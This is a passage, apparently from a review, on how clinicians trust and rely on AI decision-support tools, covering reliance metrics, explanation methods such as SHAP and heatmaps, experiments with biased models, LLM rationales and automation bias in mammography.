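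Clinicians' general attitudes to AI may be a limited guide to how they judge a particular piece of advice. In the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants who wanted to use AI in their practice gave its recommendations higher trust ratings. However, participants' initial trust in AI did not clearly predict these ratings after the researchers accounted for that wish and other characteristics.

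Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, asked what makes clinicians trust these systems in the first place. This is the review that the news site HTN summarised, and its eight themes are:

- transparency
- training and familiarity
- usability
- clinical reliability
- credibility and validation
- ethical considerations, including legal liability
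- human-centred design
- customisation and control

The main barriers were opaque algorithms, too little training and ethical problems. Sixteen of the 27 studies were qualitative, so much of this evidence is clinicians' own accounts of what affects their trust. It is useful to a hospital that wants its staff to try a new tool, but less useful for understanding appropriate reliance, because some of the eight themes can raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one. For example, a convenient interface may make clinicians trust a system regardless of how well it performs, whereas test results from patients like their own give them a reason to trust it only if it did well.

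Tun and colleagues warn that trust in an unreliable system can lead to deaths. But they included studies of trust, acceptance or reliance without requiring researchers to measure them separately, and their recommendations are meant to build trust. The review does not establish whether clinicians who trusted a system more made better decisions with it.

### Two experiments that measured trust and behaviour

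Most experiments on appropriate reliance tested lay people (20 of the 22 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). An exception is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the professional association of German dermatologists. This study is one of the 11 on attitudes in Jackson and colleagues' review.

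Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong in 5 of the 24 cases and told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate. The table combines all 5,352 decisions.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
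|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers. Their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although the AI was right in 79% of cases. Relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384) and relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569).

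The dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They switched from a right answer to wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than from a wrong answer to right advice (10%), so these figures give no sign that they could tell which advice to follow. Küper and colleagues did find that the dermatologists gave right advice more weight than wrong advice, but the difference was very small and the average weight was about 0.1 for both.

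The scoring may have affected these rates, because answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 after wrong advice about a benign lesion was scored as going from right to wrong, even though she had only become undecided. If she had started at 35 on a malignant lesion, she would have had to move past 60 to be scored as following right advice. Dermatologists who were undecided at first needed only a small move in the right direction.

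Dermatologists who trusted the AI more gave its advice more weight, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation between them. They accepted more correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) and more incorrect advice (lower relative self-reliance). More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and accepted less of both correct and incorrect advice.

Küper and colleagues state that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% of the variation in relative self-reliance. Their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the larger figures are probably correlation coefficients (0.24 and 0.21) reported as percentages. The smaller figures may somewhat understate the link, because dermatologists had, on average, fewer than three cases each in which they were right and the AI was wrong, which makes individual rates very imprecise. The trust questions also referred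 to the system the dermatologists had just used, so the influence between trust and their experience with its advice could have run in both directions.

People's reports of their own reliance are also a limited guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, participants who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43). Self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

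The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, in which nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, seems to show the opposite of Küper's result. All participants first saw four correct recommendations and then a wrong one. In one of the two groups, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 out of 7 when the wrong recommendation appeared, before anyone had learned it was wrong. Even so, 16 of the 34 participants in that group accepted it, as did 12 of 34 in the other group. Participants had some reason to be careful, since they lost points for accepting wrong advice.

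Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept advice they doubt because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, but the result does not depend on this choice. When those decisions are excluded, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with the low reliance that Küper and colleagues found, and point to differences in participants and tasks. But much of the contrast may come from how the two teams measured reliance. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, so they could not tell whether those who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone. The dermatologists also ended with a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong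 (625 of 1,115), but in 543 of those 625 cases they were wrong before they saw the advice. The 50% figure for nurses and physicians therefore does not measure how often the AI misled them. To measure that, researchers who design experiments around wrong advice need a comparison with unaided decisions.

### Judging a decision by what the clinician could know

The conditional rates depend on the correct answer, which the clinician does not know when she decides. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans of a certain kind and knows that a program is right on 95% of them. If she has no other information, following the program is the sensible choice, but she counts as over-reliant if this scan is one of its rare mistakes. A doctor who rejects a usually reliable program's advice out of irritation counts as appropriately self-reliant if the advice happens to be wrong.

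Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for judging reliance on AI. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed the AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person chose the better strategy, whether following the AI or not, given how well they could expect the AI and themselves to perform.

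Whether a clinician's reliance counts as appropriate can depend on the standard used. In the 100-case example, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If nothing about a case indicates who is right, the best policy is to accept the AI's answer every time, which gives 80 right answers. By the outcome standard, a clinician who does this over-relies in 10 cases, and her relative self-reliance is zero. Yet she gets more cases right than Clinician A, who got 78, or a clinician who accepts the AI's answer in a random two-thirds of the disagreements to match its success rate, who would get about 77.

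Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, develop a method based on this objection. They point out that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that they should accept more advice. But in some of these studies, researchers examined the errors and found that most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should accept less.

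Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, makes the best possible use of it, and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. A person who follows the AI more often than this ideal over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies. They then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

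- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that the 100 cases do contain enough information to show who is right in each disagreement. The ideal decision-maker then accepts the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements and gets 90 cases right. Clinicians A and B both accepted 16, so both under-relied. Someone who accepted 16 answers but chose them perfectly would get 86 right. Both clinicians lose 4 correct answers because they accepted too little advice. A loses another 8 because of errors in which advice she accepted, and B loses another 16 for the same reason.

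The two losses may need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often the AI is right could be told its accuracy. People who know its accuracy but still choose badly may need better information about each case, or a stronger incentive to think about it. The method also takes account of how serious each mistake is. Following the AI is a small error at most when it and the clinician were about equally likely to be right, but a serious one when the clinician was far more likely to be right. Researchers could also give a missed cancer more weight than an unnecessary biopsy.

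There are good arguments for the outcome standard. Luck matters much less over hundreds of decisions than in a single one. If clinicians accept right advice far more often than wrong advice, they are probably responding to something real in the cases, and the conditional rates will reflect this. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to score 100% on both rates, because some of an AI's errors are random and a person cannot learn to recognise them. They consider reliance appropriate if the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone, a demanding test that even Clinician A fails.

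The strategy standard is also hard to apply in practice. In an experiment, researchers have the correct answer for every case, so they can estimate how likely the AI was to be right given what participants saw. A hospital may know a program's overall accuracy but not its accuracy for a 90-year-old with two rare diseases, the kind of patient for whom a doctor most needs to know it. The outcome standard therefore seems better for comparing systems or designs over many cases, while the strategy standard is fairer to a clinician whose decision turned out badly.

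Clinicians can sometimes check whether advice is right. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that draws a path through a maze. A person can see whether the path crosses a wall much more quickly than they could solve the maze. Similarly, a radiologist can look at the spot where a program has marked a fracture. If the break is plainly not there and she accepts the finding without looking, she has relied on the program badly by either standard. A doctor who sees a 12% risk of sepsis has nothing comparable to look at, and Fok and Weld argue that most tasks, including medical ones, do not allow such easy checks.

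## Understanding an AI output and what explanations add

A doctor cannot easily check a predicted 12% risk of sepsis, so many developers add an explanation to help. An explanation is anything the system displays to show why it produced an output, such as a heatmap or a list of factors. But the doctor might want to understand at least four things about the prediction, and why the system produced it is only one of them.

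### Four things a clinician can understand

She first has to know what the output means, for example whether the 12% refers to the next six hours or to the patient's whole stay. Researchers can test this by asking her to explain the number in her own words or to choose between several interpretations.

She may also understand why the system gave this patient a 12% risk. If she does, she should be able to predict its output for a slightly different patient. Researchers can test this by raising the blood pressure in the record, asking her whether the predicted risk will go up or down, and running the system to see if she was right.

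Understanding what an output means is different from knowing how often such outputs are right. Suppose a hospital sends an alert whenever a patient's predicted risk of sepsis reaches 12%. Even if the percentages are accurate, 88 of every 100 patients who score exactly 12% will not develop sepsis. Researchers can ask a doctor how many alerts she thinks are false and compare her estimate with the hospital's records.

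Finally, the clinician may know which patients the system fails on. A system can do well overall but badly on people with kidney failure. Researchers can test this knowledge by including cases of a kind the system is known to get wrong and seeing which outputs she disregards.

A clinician can have some of this knowledge without the rest. One doctor may know that a high lactate level raised the score, but not that the system overrates lactate in patients with liver disease. A colleague may not know how the system works but have learned that its alerts after surgery are usually false, which probably makes her better placed to decide whether to act on one.

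*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether it was evaluated on similar patients and what happens when it is wrong. None of the seven is about why a particular patient got a particular score. Clinicians may struggle to get answers to these questions. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, notes that the accuracy, explainability and risk of harm of AI tools are often unknown or not communicated to users.

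### Why feeling that one understands is not enough

Researchers seldom run the tests described above. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Nearly all the studies included people with medical training. Researchers evaluated understanding most often, in 33 studies, followed by trust, in about 30. To measure understanding, they most often asked participants whether they understood. Only two studies used a questionnaire to test participants' picture of how the system worked, and a third explored it in interviews.

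The review separates understanding an explanation from understanding the model behind it. In one of the studies, most experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the most influential factors. But the charts did not make the model itself clear to them, which a questionnaire about the charts alone would not have shown.

Another study asked users of a tool called CORONET whether they understood when and why it might give a wrong recommendation. This is the right subject to ask about because it concerns the patients for whom the system fails, but clinicians could say they understood without being able to name any such patient.

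Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Explanations may make this worse, because a chart can be easy to read even when it shows the wrong factors. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

A more demanding test is to show clinicians false explanations. If these help as much as real ones, the clinicians are not using what the explanations contain. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test with ten cases. The researchers created false explanations by shuffling the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that the results did not match even a rare but plausible patient. Physicians then saw these explanations when choosing insulin doses, without knowing they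 were false.

The 82 studies have other weaknesses. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused a question from an earlier study, so understanding scores can't be compared across studies. Only 23 of the 82 studies measured how well people did the task with the system's help.

### What each kind of explanation shows

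The table describes the main kinds of explanation that clinicians see.

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Which parts of an image most influenced the output | What the system detected there |
| List of factors | How much each item in the record raised or lowered the score | Whether the item matters medically or only tends to accompany the disease |
| Similar cases | Earlier patients whom the system treats as alike, often with their diagnoses | In what respect they are alike |
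| Counterfactual | A change to the patient's data that would have altered the output | Whether the same change would help the patient |
| Written rationale | An argument for the output in ordinary medical language | Whether the system reached its answer that way |

Heatmaps and lists of factors are the most common types of explanation. Together they appear in 58 of the 82 studies, compared with 14 for similar cases and 8 for counterfactuals. Some studies combined several types.

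The most common method, SHAP, comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a system gives a patient it knows nothing about a 4% risk of sepsis. It gives 7% if it knows only that her lactate is high, 6% if it knows only that her blood pressure is low, and 12% if it knows both. Lactate adds 3 points if the system learns of it first and 6 points if it learns of it second, so its contribution is the average, 4.5. Blood pressure adds 2 or 5 points, so its contribution is 3.5. With more factors, the method averages over every possible order. The contributions always add up to the score:

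*score = baseline + sum of the contributions of all factors* (here 4 + 4.5 + 3.5 = 12)

The list therefore accounts for the whole 12%, but it shows how the model calculated that figure, not what is happening in the patient's body. If the model has learned that patients are sicker when their doctors order a certain test, the test will appear on the list, even though ordering it doesn't make patients ill.

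All the explanations in the table are usually local, meaning they concern one output for one patient. A global explanation describes the system as a whole, for example which factors it generally relies on or how accurate it is. Of the 82 studies, 69 used only local explanations, 4 only global ones, and 9 both. Researchers have thus concentrated on explaining why a system gave a particular output. Such explanations can at best give a rough idea of how often the system is right and for whom it fails.

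Some evidence favours local explanations. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which local explanations improved performance more than global ones did, and another in which they increased agreement with the AI, which is not necessarily a benefit. Two further studies compared different kinds of local explanation and found no difference in performance.

### Mixed effects on decisions

Thirteen of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of advice alone.

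In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging because clinicians accepted it more often. Two of these studies are also among the five that found an improvement. A study can find both effects because most advice in an experiment is usually right. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the net effect is a gain of 2.6 points. If it is right in 70%, the net effect is a loss of 0.2 points. Explanations could therefore lower overall accuracy at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the study, because the AI may be right less often there.

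The effects on trust and similar attitudes were just as mixed, with increases in four studies, decreases in three and no change in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the system explained incorrect advice.

Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported drawbacks, so at least seven reported both. The benefits included more accurate diagnoses and output that clinicians found easier to interpret. The drawbacks were mainly extra mental effort and over-reliance by users who overestimated the AI's certainty.

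Better studies do little to clarify what explanations add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study identified in the review as the most rigorous compared three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

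In another of the eight studies, which is more relevant to clinical practice, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The heatmap always came last, so the 0.8-point gain includes any benefit from looking at the scan again.

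### A biased model and the heatmaps that exposed it

An explanation that usually adds little might still be worth having if it helps clinicians catch a serious error. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their systems' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether reviewing that logic protects clinicians from a model with a systematic bias.

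The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

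Participants first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with an AI model's ratings of the same three diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three.

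One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heatmap for a patient without pneumonia. The highlighted areas lay outside the lungs and over the bones, whose density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so this was a clear sign that something was wrong.

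| AI input | Change from baseline accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so some benefit is possible. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

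To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the colour over the bones, know that it marked what the model had relied on, and conclude that the rating was worthless for this patient. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A written warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 would have spared them most of these steps. However, only someone who had already discovered the bias could write that warning, and much of the appeal of explanations is that they might reveal flaws nobody has found yet.

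Participants in the experiment saw only three biased outputs each, so they had little chance to learn from experience. The experiment also tested only heatmaps, which need more interpretation than an explanation in words.

### Written rationales and citations

Language models can give their reasons in sentences. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three formats:

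- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list of five diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

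Part of this advantage may come from GPT-4's accuracy rather than its explanations. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% in the plain format. This difference of one case in 20 could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five percentage points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, but the reported percentages imply that there were only eight such cases.

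Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

| Format | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
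| Five possible diagnoses (match with the first) | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% (all explanations incorrect) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. But they agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who received hardly any explanation, so the table provides no evidence that the reasoning itself helped them catch errors. They also agreed with correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. This comparison is rough because the cases differed, but radiologists who were checking each step would probably have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty.

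The radiologists' opinions would not have revealed any of this. They rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

A system can also cite its sources so that clinicians can check its answer against them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches medical texts, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with the system. Before giving a final answer, they judged whether each passage supported the system's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

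The physicians' judgements about the passages were informative. According to majority ratings, the system was right in 92.9% of questions where at least one passage supported its answer and in 65.8% of the others. The physicians' own decisions followed these judgements closely:

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
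| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Still, the system was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 disagreements in the first column. Following it in those disagreements was therefore a good policy by the strategy standard, which is whether a person made sensible use of what they could know. The policy failed when the system was wrong and had found a passage that was on the right subject but did not prove its answer.

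Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages experimentally, so the table does not show that the citations caused the switches. A physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more willing both to call a passage supportive and to change her mind. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

### The argument that explanations enable challenge

Regulators and researchers who expect explanations to protect patients rely on an argument with several premises:

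1. The explanation reflects what actually determined the output.
2. When the output is wrong, the explanation usually contains a sign of this.
3. Clinicians notice the sign and recognise what it means.
4. They then give the advice less weight, and good-looking explanations do not lead them to accept more wrong advice in other cases.

If all four hold, clinicians with explanations will reject more wrong advice than clinicians without them.

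Studies with users have rarely tested the assumption that an explanation gives the model's real reasons. Only one of the 82 studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues did so. The assumption is least secure for written rationales, because a language model can produce a plausible argument that played no part in its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research that found such explanations unfaithful to the model's decision.

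Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of error. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the bones, a heatmap will highlight the bones, and a clinician can see the mistake. But if the model uses the right spot and mistakes a scar for a tumour, the heatmap doesn't reveal the error, because it would highlight the same spot for a real tumour. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, in 23 of the 48 cases where physicians had been right and the system was wrong, the passages seemed to them to support the system's answer, so they noticed no sign there of its error.

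The evidence weakens the third premise most. Jabbour and colleagues tested it under nearly ideal conditions, using heatmaps that pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, and clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine points. Their results do not show whether participants overlooked this sign, misread it, or noticed it and followed the rating anyway. The last would contradict the fourth premise. The three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more damaging also count against the fourth premise, and they link it to automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight.

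However, clinicians can sometimes use an explanation to challenge advice. When physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues found no support in the passages, they kept 23 of 25 right answers. Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust and understanding. Clinicians probably challenge advice best when the check is simple, such as comparing a claim with a passage that is supposed to prove it. But physicians without a supporting passage also rejected 33 of 50 right answers, so some of their resistance to wrong advice was resistance to advice in general.

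### Matching explanations to the decision

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poorly chosen ones. A heatmap gives information about the model, when the clinician wants to know about her patient. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this reply in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They treat an AI display as a collection of separate pieces of information, or "reasoning cues", and ask how each one affects a clinician's thinking, not just whether she accepts a recommendation.

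The researchers studied the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, where doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. They first followed six care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients from a research database, three with AI and one without.

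The AI found the 100 most similar earlier patients and drew all its information from them. The eight cues were:

- features the patient shared with similar patients
- features that were unusual
- a risk score
- a difference in risk between treatment plans
- how often other clinicians had chosen a plan
- whether most of them had chosen the same one
- the mere mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

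Cues about unusual features influenced physicians, but the researchers saw no sign that cues about features shared with similar patients did. For one patient, the display noted a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids, although her latest scan showed no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence and concluded that the disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre of fluid.

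This is close to what supporters of explanations hope for. The physicians noticed a contradiction in the patient's record and investigated it, rather than accepting or rejecting a verdict, and they reached the opposite conclusion from the one the AI would have suggested. Other physicians reconsidered a plan after learning that hardly any of their peers had chosen it for similar patients. When the AI recommended something they thought was wrong, some worked out why they disagreed and became more confident in their own diagnosis.

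The physicians did not want help with steps that guidelines already settle, except to confirm what they were doing. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as when to withdraw treatment from a patient who is recovering. For these decisions, they preferred concrete figures about comparable patients, which one physician called "true data", to a general recommendation.

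Sivaraman and colleagues use the same idea to explain why earlier experiments disagree. Chen and colleagues found that examples helped people more than highlighted features, while Prinster and colleagues found the reverse in a study of chest X-rays. The two teams gave their explanations the same names but showed people different information. Chen's team showed whether the AI had been right on the examples, which gave people some idea of how often it was right. Highlighted features cannot provide that, and in Chen's study they all had equal visual weight. Prinster's team showed just one example, and its highlighting drew people's attention to a single region of the X-ray.

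This is a good reason not to conclude from the experiment with biased models that all explanations fail, or treat Jackson and colleagues' 13 studies as 13 tests of the same thing. It is weaker evidence that better-matched explanations improve care, because Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians' decisions were right, and only five or six physicians saw each combination of patient and display.

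Some of the observed influence was also indiscriminate. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 did so. The mention had this effect whatever else the display showed about the plan. The doctors who originally treated this patient had not chosen diuretics. That doesn't prove the nine were wrong, but a cue that makes people consider a good plan can presumably make them consider a bad one.

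Any two experiments differ in some detail of what they displayed, so researchers who compare results afterwards also risk attributing a difference to a detail that had no effect. To find out which details matter, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest starting with a complete display, removing one cue at a time, and measuring whether decisions get better or worse.

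## Accepting wrong advice: automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight. Some physicians considered diuretics after an AI display mentioned them, but Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell whether this was a mistake. In experiments on automation bias, researchers know that some of the advice is wrong, so they can count the mistakes that follow it.

### Errors of commission and omission

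*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias: using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or suggestion, as when a doctor withholds a drug the patient needs because of a false warning. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously because no warning appeared.

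Errors of omission are easy to miss. A hospital's records may show which alerts clinicians accepted or dismissed, but they have no entry for an alert that should have appeared and didn't. Measures of reliance that count accepted and rejected advice don't capture these errors either.

Errors of commission are easier to count, but not every one is a sign of bias. Following a usually reliable program can be sensible even when its advice turns out to be wrong. Clinicians may also have made the same mistake before seeing the advice, as Küper's dermatologists usually had. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, classed an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without AI.

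### From aviation to prescribing

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, notes that autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect automated guidance impaired their decisions.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence, focusing on health care. They acknowledged that most studies found better overall performance with decision support, but argued that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, they reviewed 74 papers and called the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". This supports the claim that the bias exists, but a hospital can't use it to predict how often a particular tool will mislead its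 staff.

Electronic prescribing software can cause errors of commission, when a prescriber follows a false alert, and errors of omission, when a prescriber misses a problem because the software displayed no alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both in the same experiment. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, so switching the alerts off would have caused errors too. The researchers concluded that the key to avoiding both kinds of error is for prescribers to check the software against other information.

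Two members of that team also published a review in 2017 that compared research on automation in health care with research in other fields. Earlier work had linked automation bias to complex or difficult tasks, but researchers had no agreed way to measure complexity. The review instead links the bias to how hard the output is to verify. If this is right, automation bias should be worst where checking an answer takes about as much effort as finding it, as with a program's overall assessment of a mammogram.

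Wrong advice may also take more effort to deal with than right advice, because refuting a wrong suggestion and starting again probably puts more load on working memory than agreeing with a correct one. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment with residents (doctors in specialist training), raises this possibility, but the researchers did not think effort could fully explain where the residents looked.

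### Wrong and missing prompts on mammograms

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

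| Radiologists' experience | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists at all three experience levels did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested only those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong category in over half of the cases.

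The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones and not with reading alone. If very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time without any suggestion, for example, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and correct ones raised it by about 12, which together make up the 37-point difference in the table. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference actually came from each.

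Dratsch's figures count only the exact category as correct, so some of the wrong answers may also have mattered little for patients. Neighbouring categories can have similar consequences for treatment, which is why the study of breast imaging trainees grouped categories 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a study by Taib and colleagues (2026) that tested errors of omission and did compare the results with unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used AI.

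This is more direct evidence of harm than the comparison between right and wrong suggestions, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the evidence comes from ten readers and a test set with unusually many AI errors. The drop is consistent with the idea that verification matters. To check that the software has missed nothing, a radiologist has to search the whole image rather than one marked spot.

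### Physicians trained to question AI

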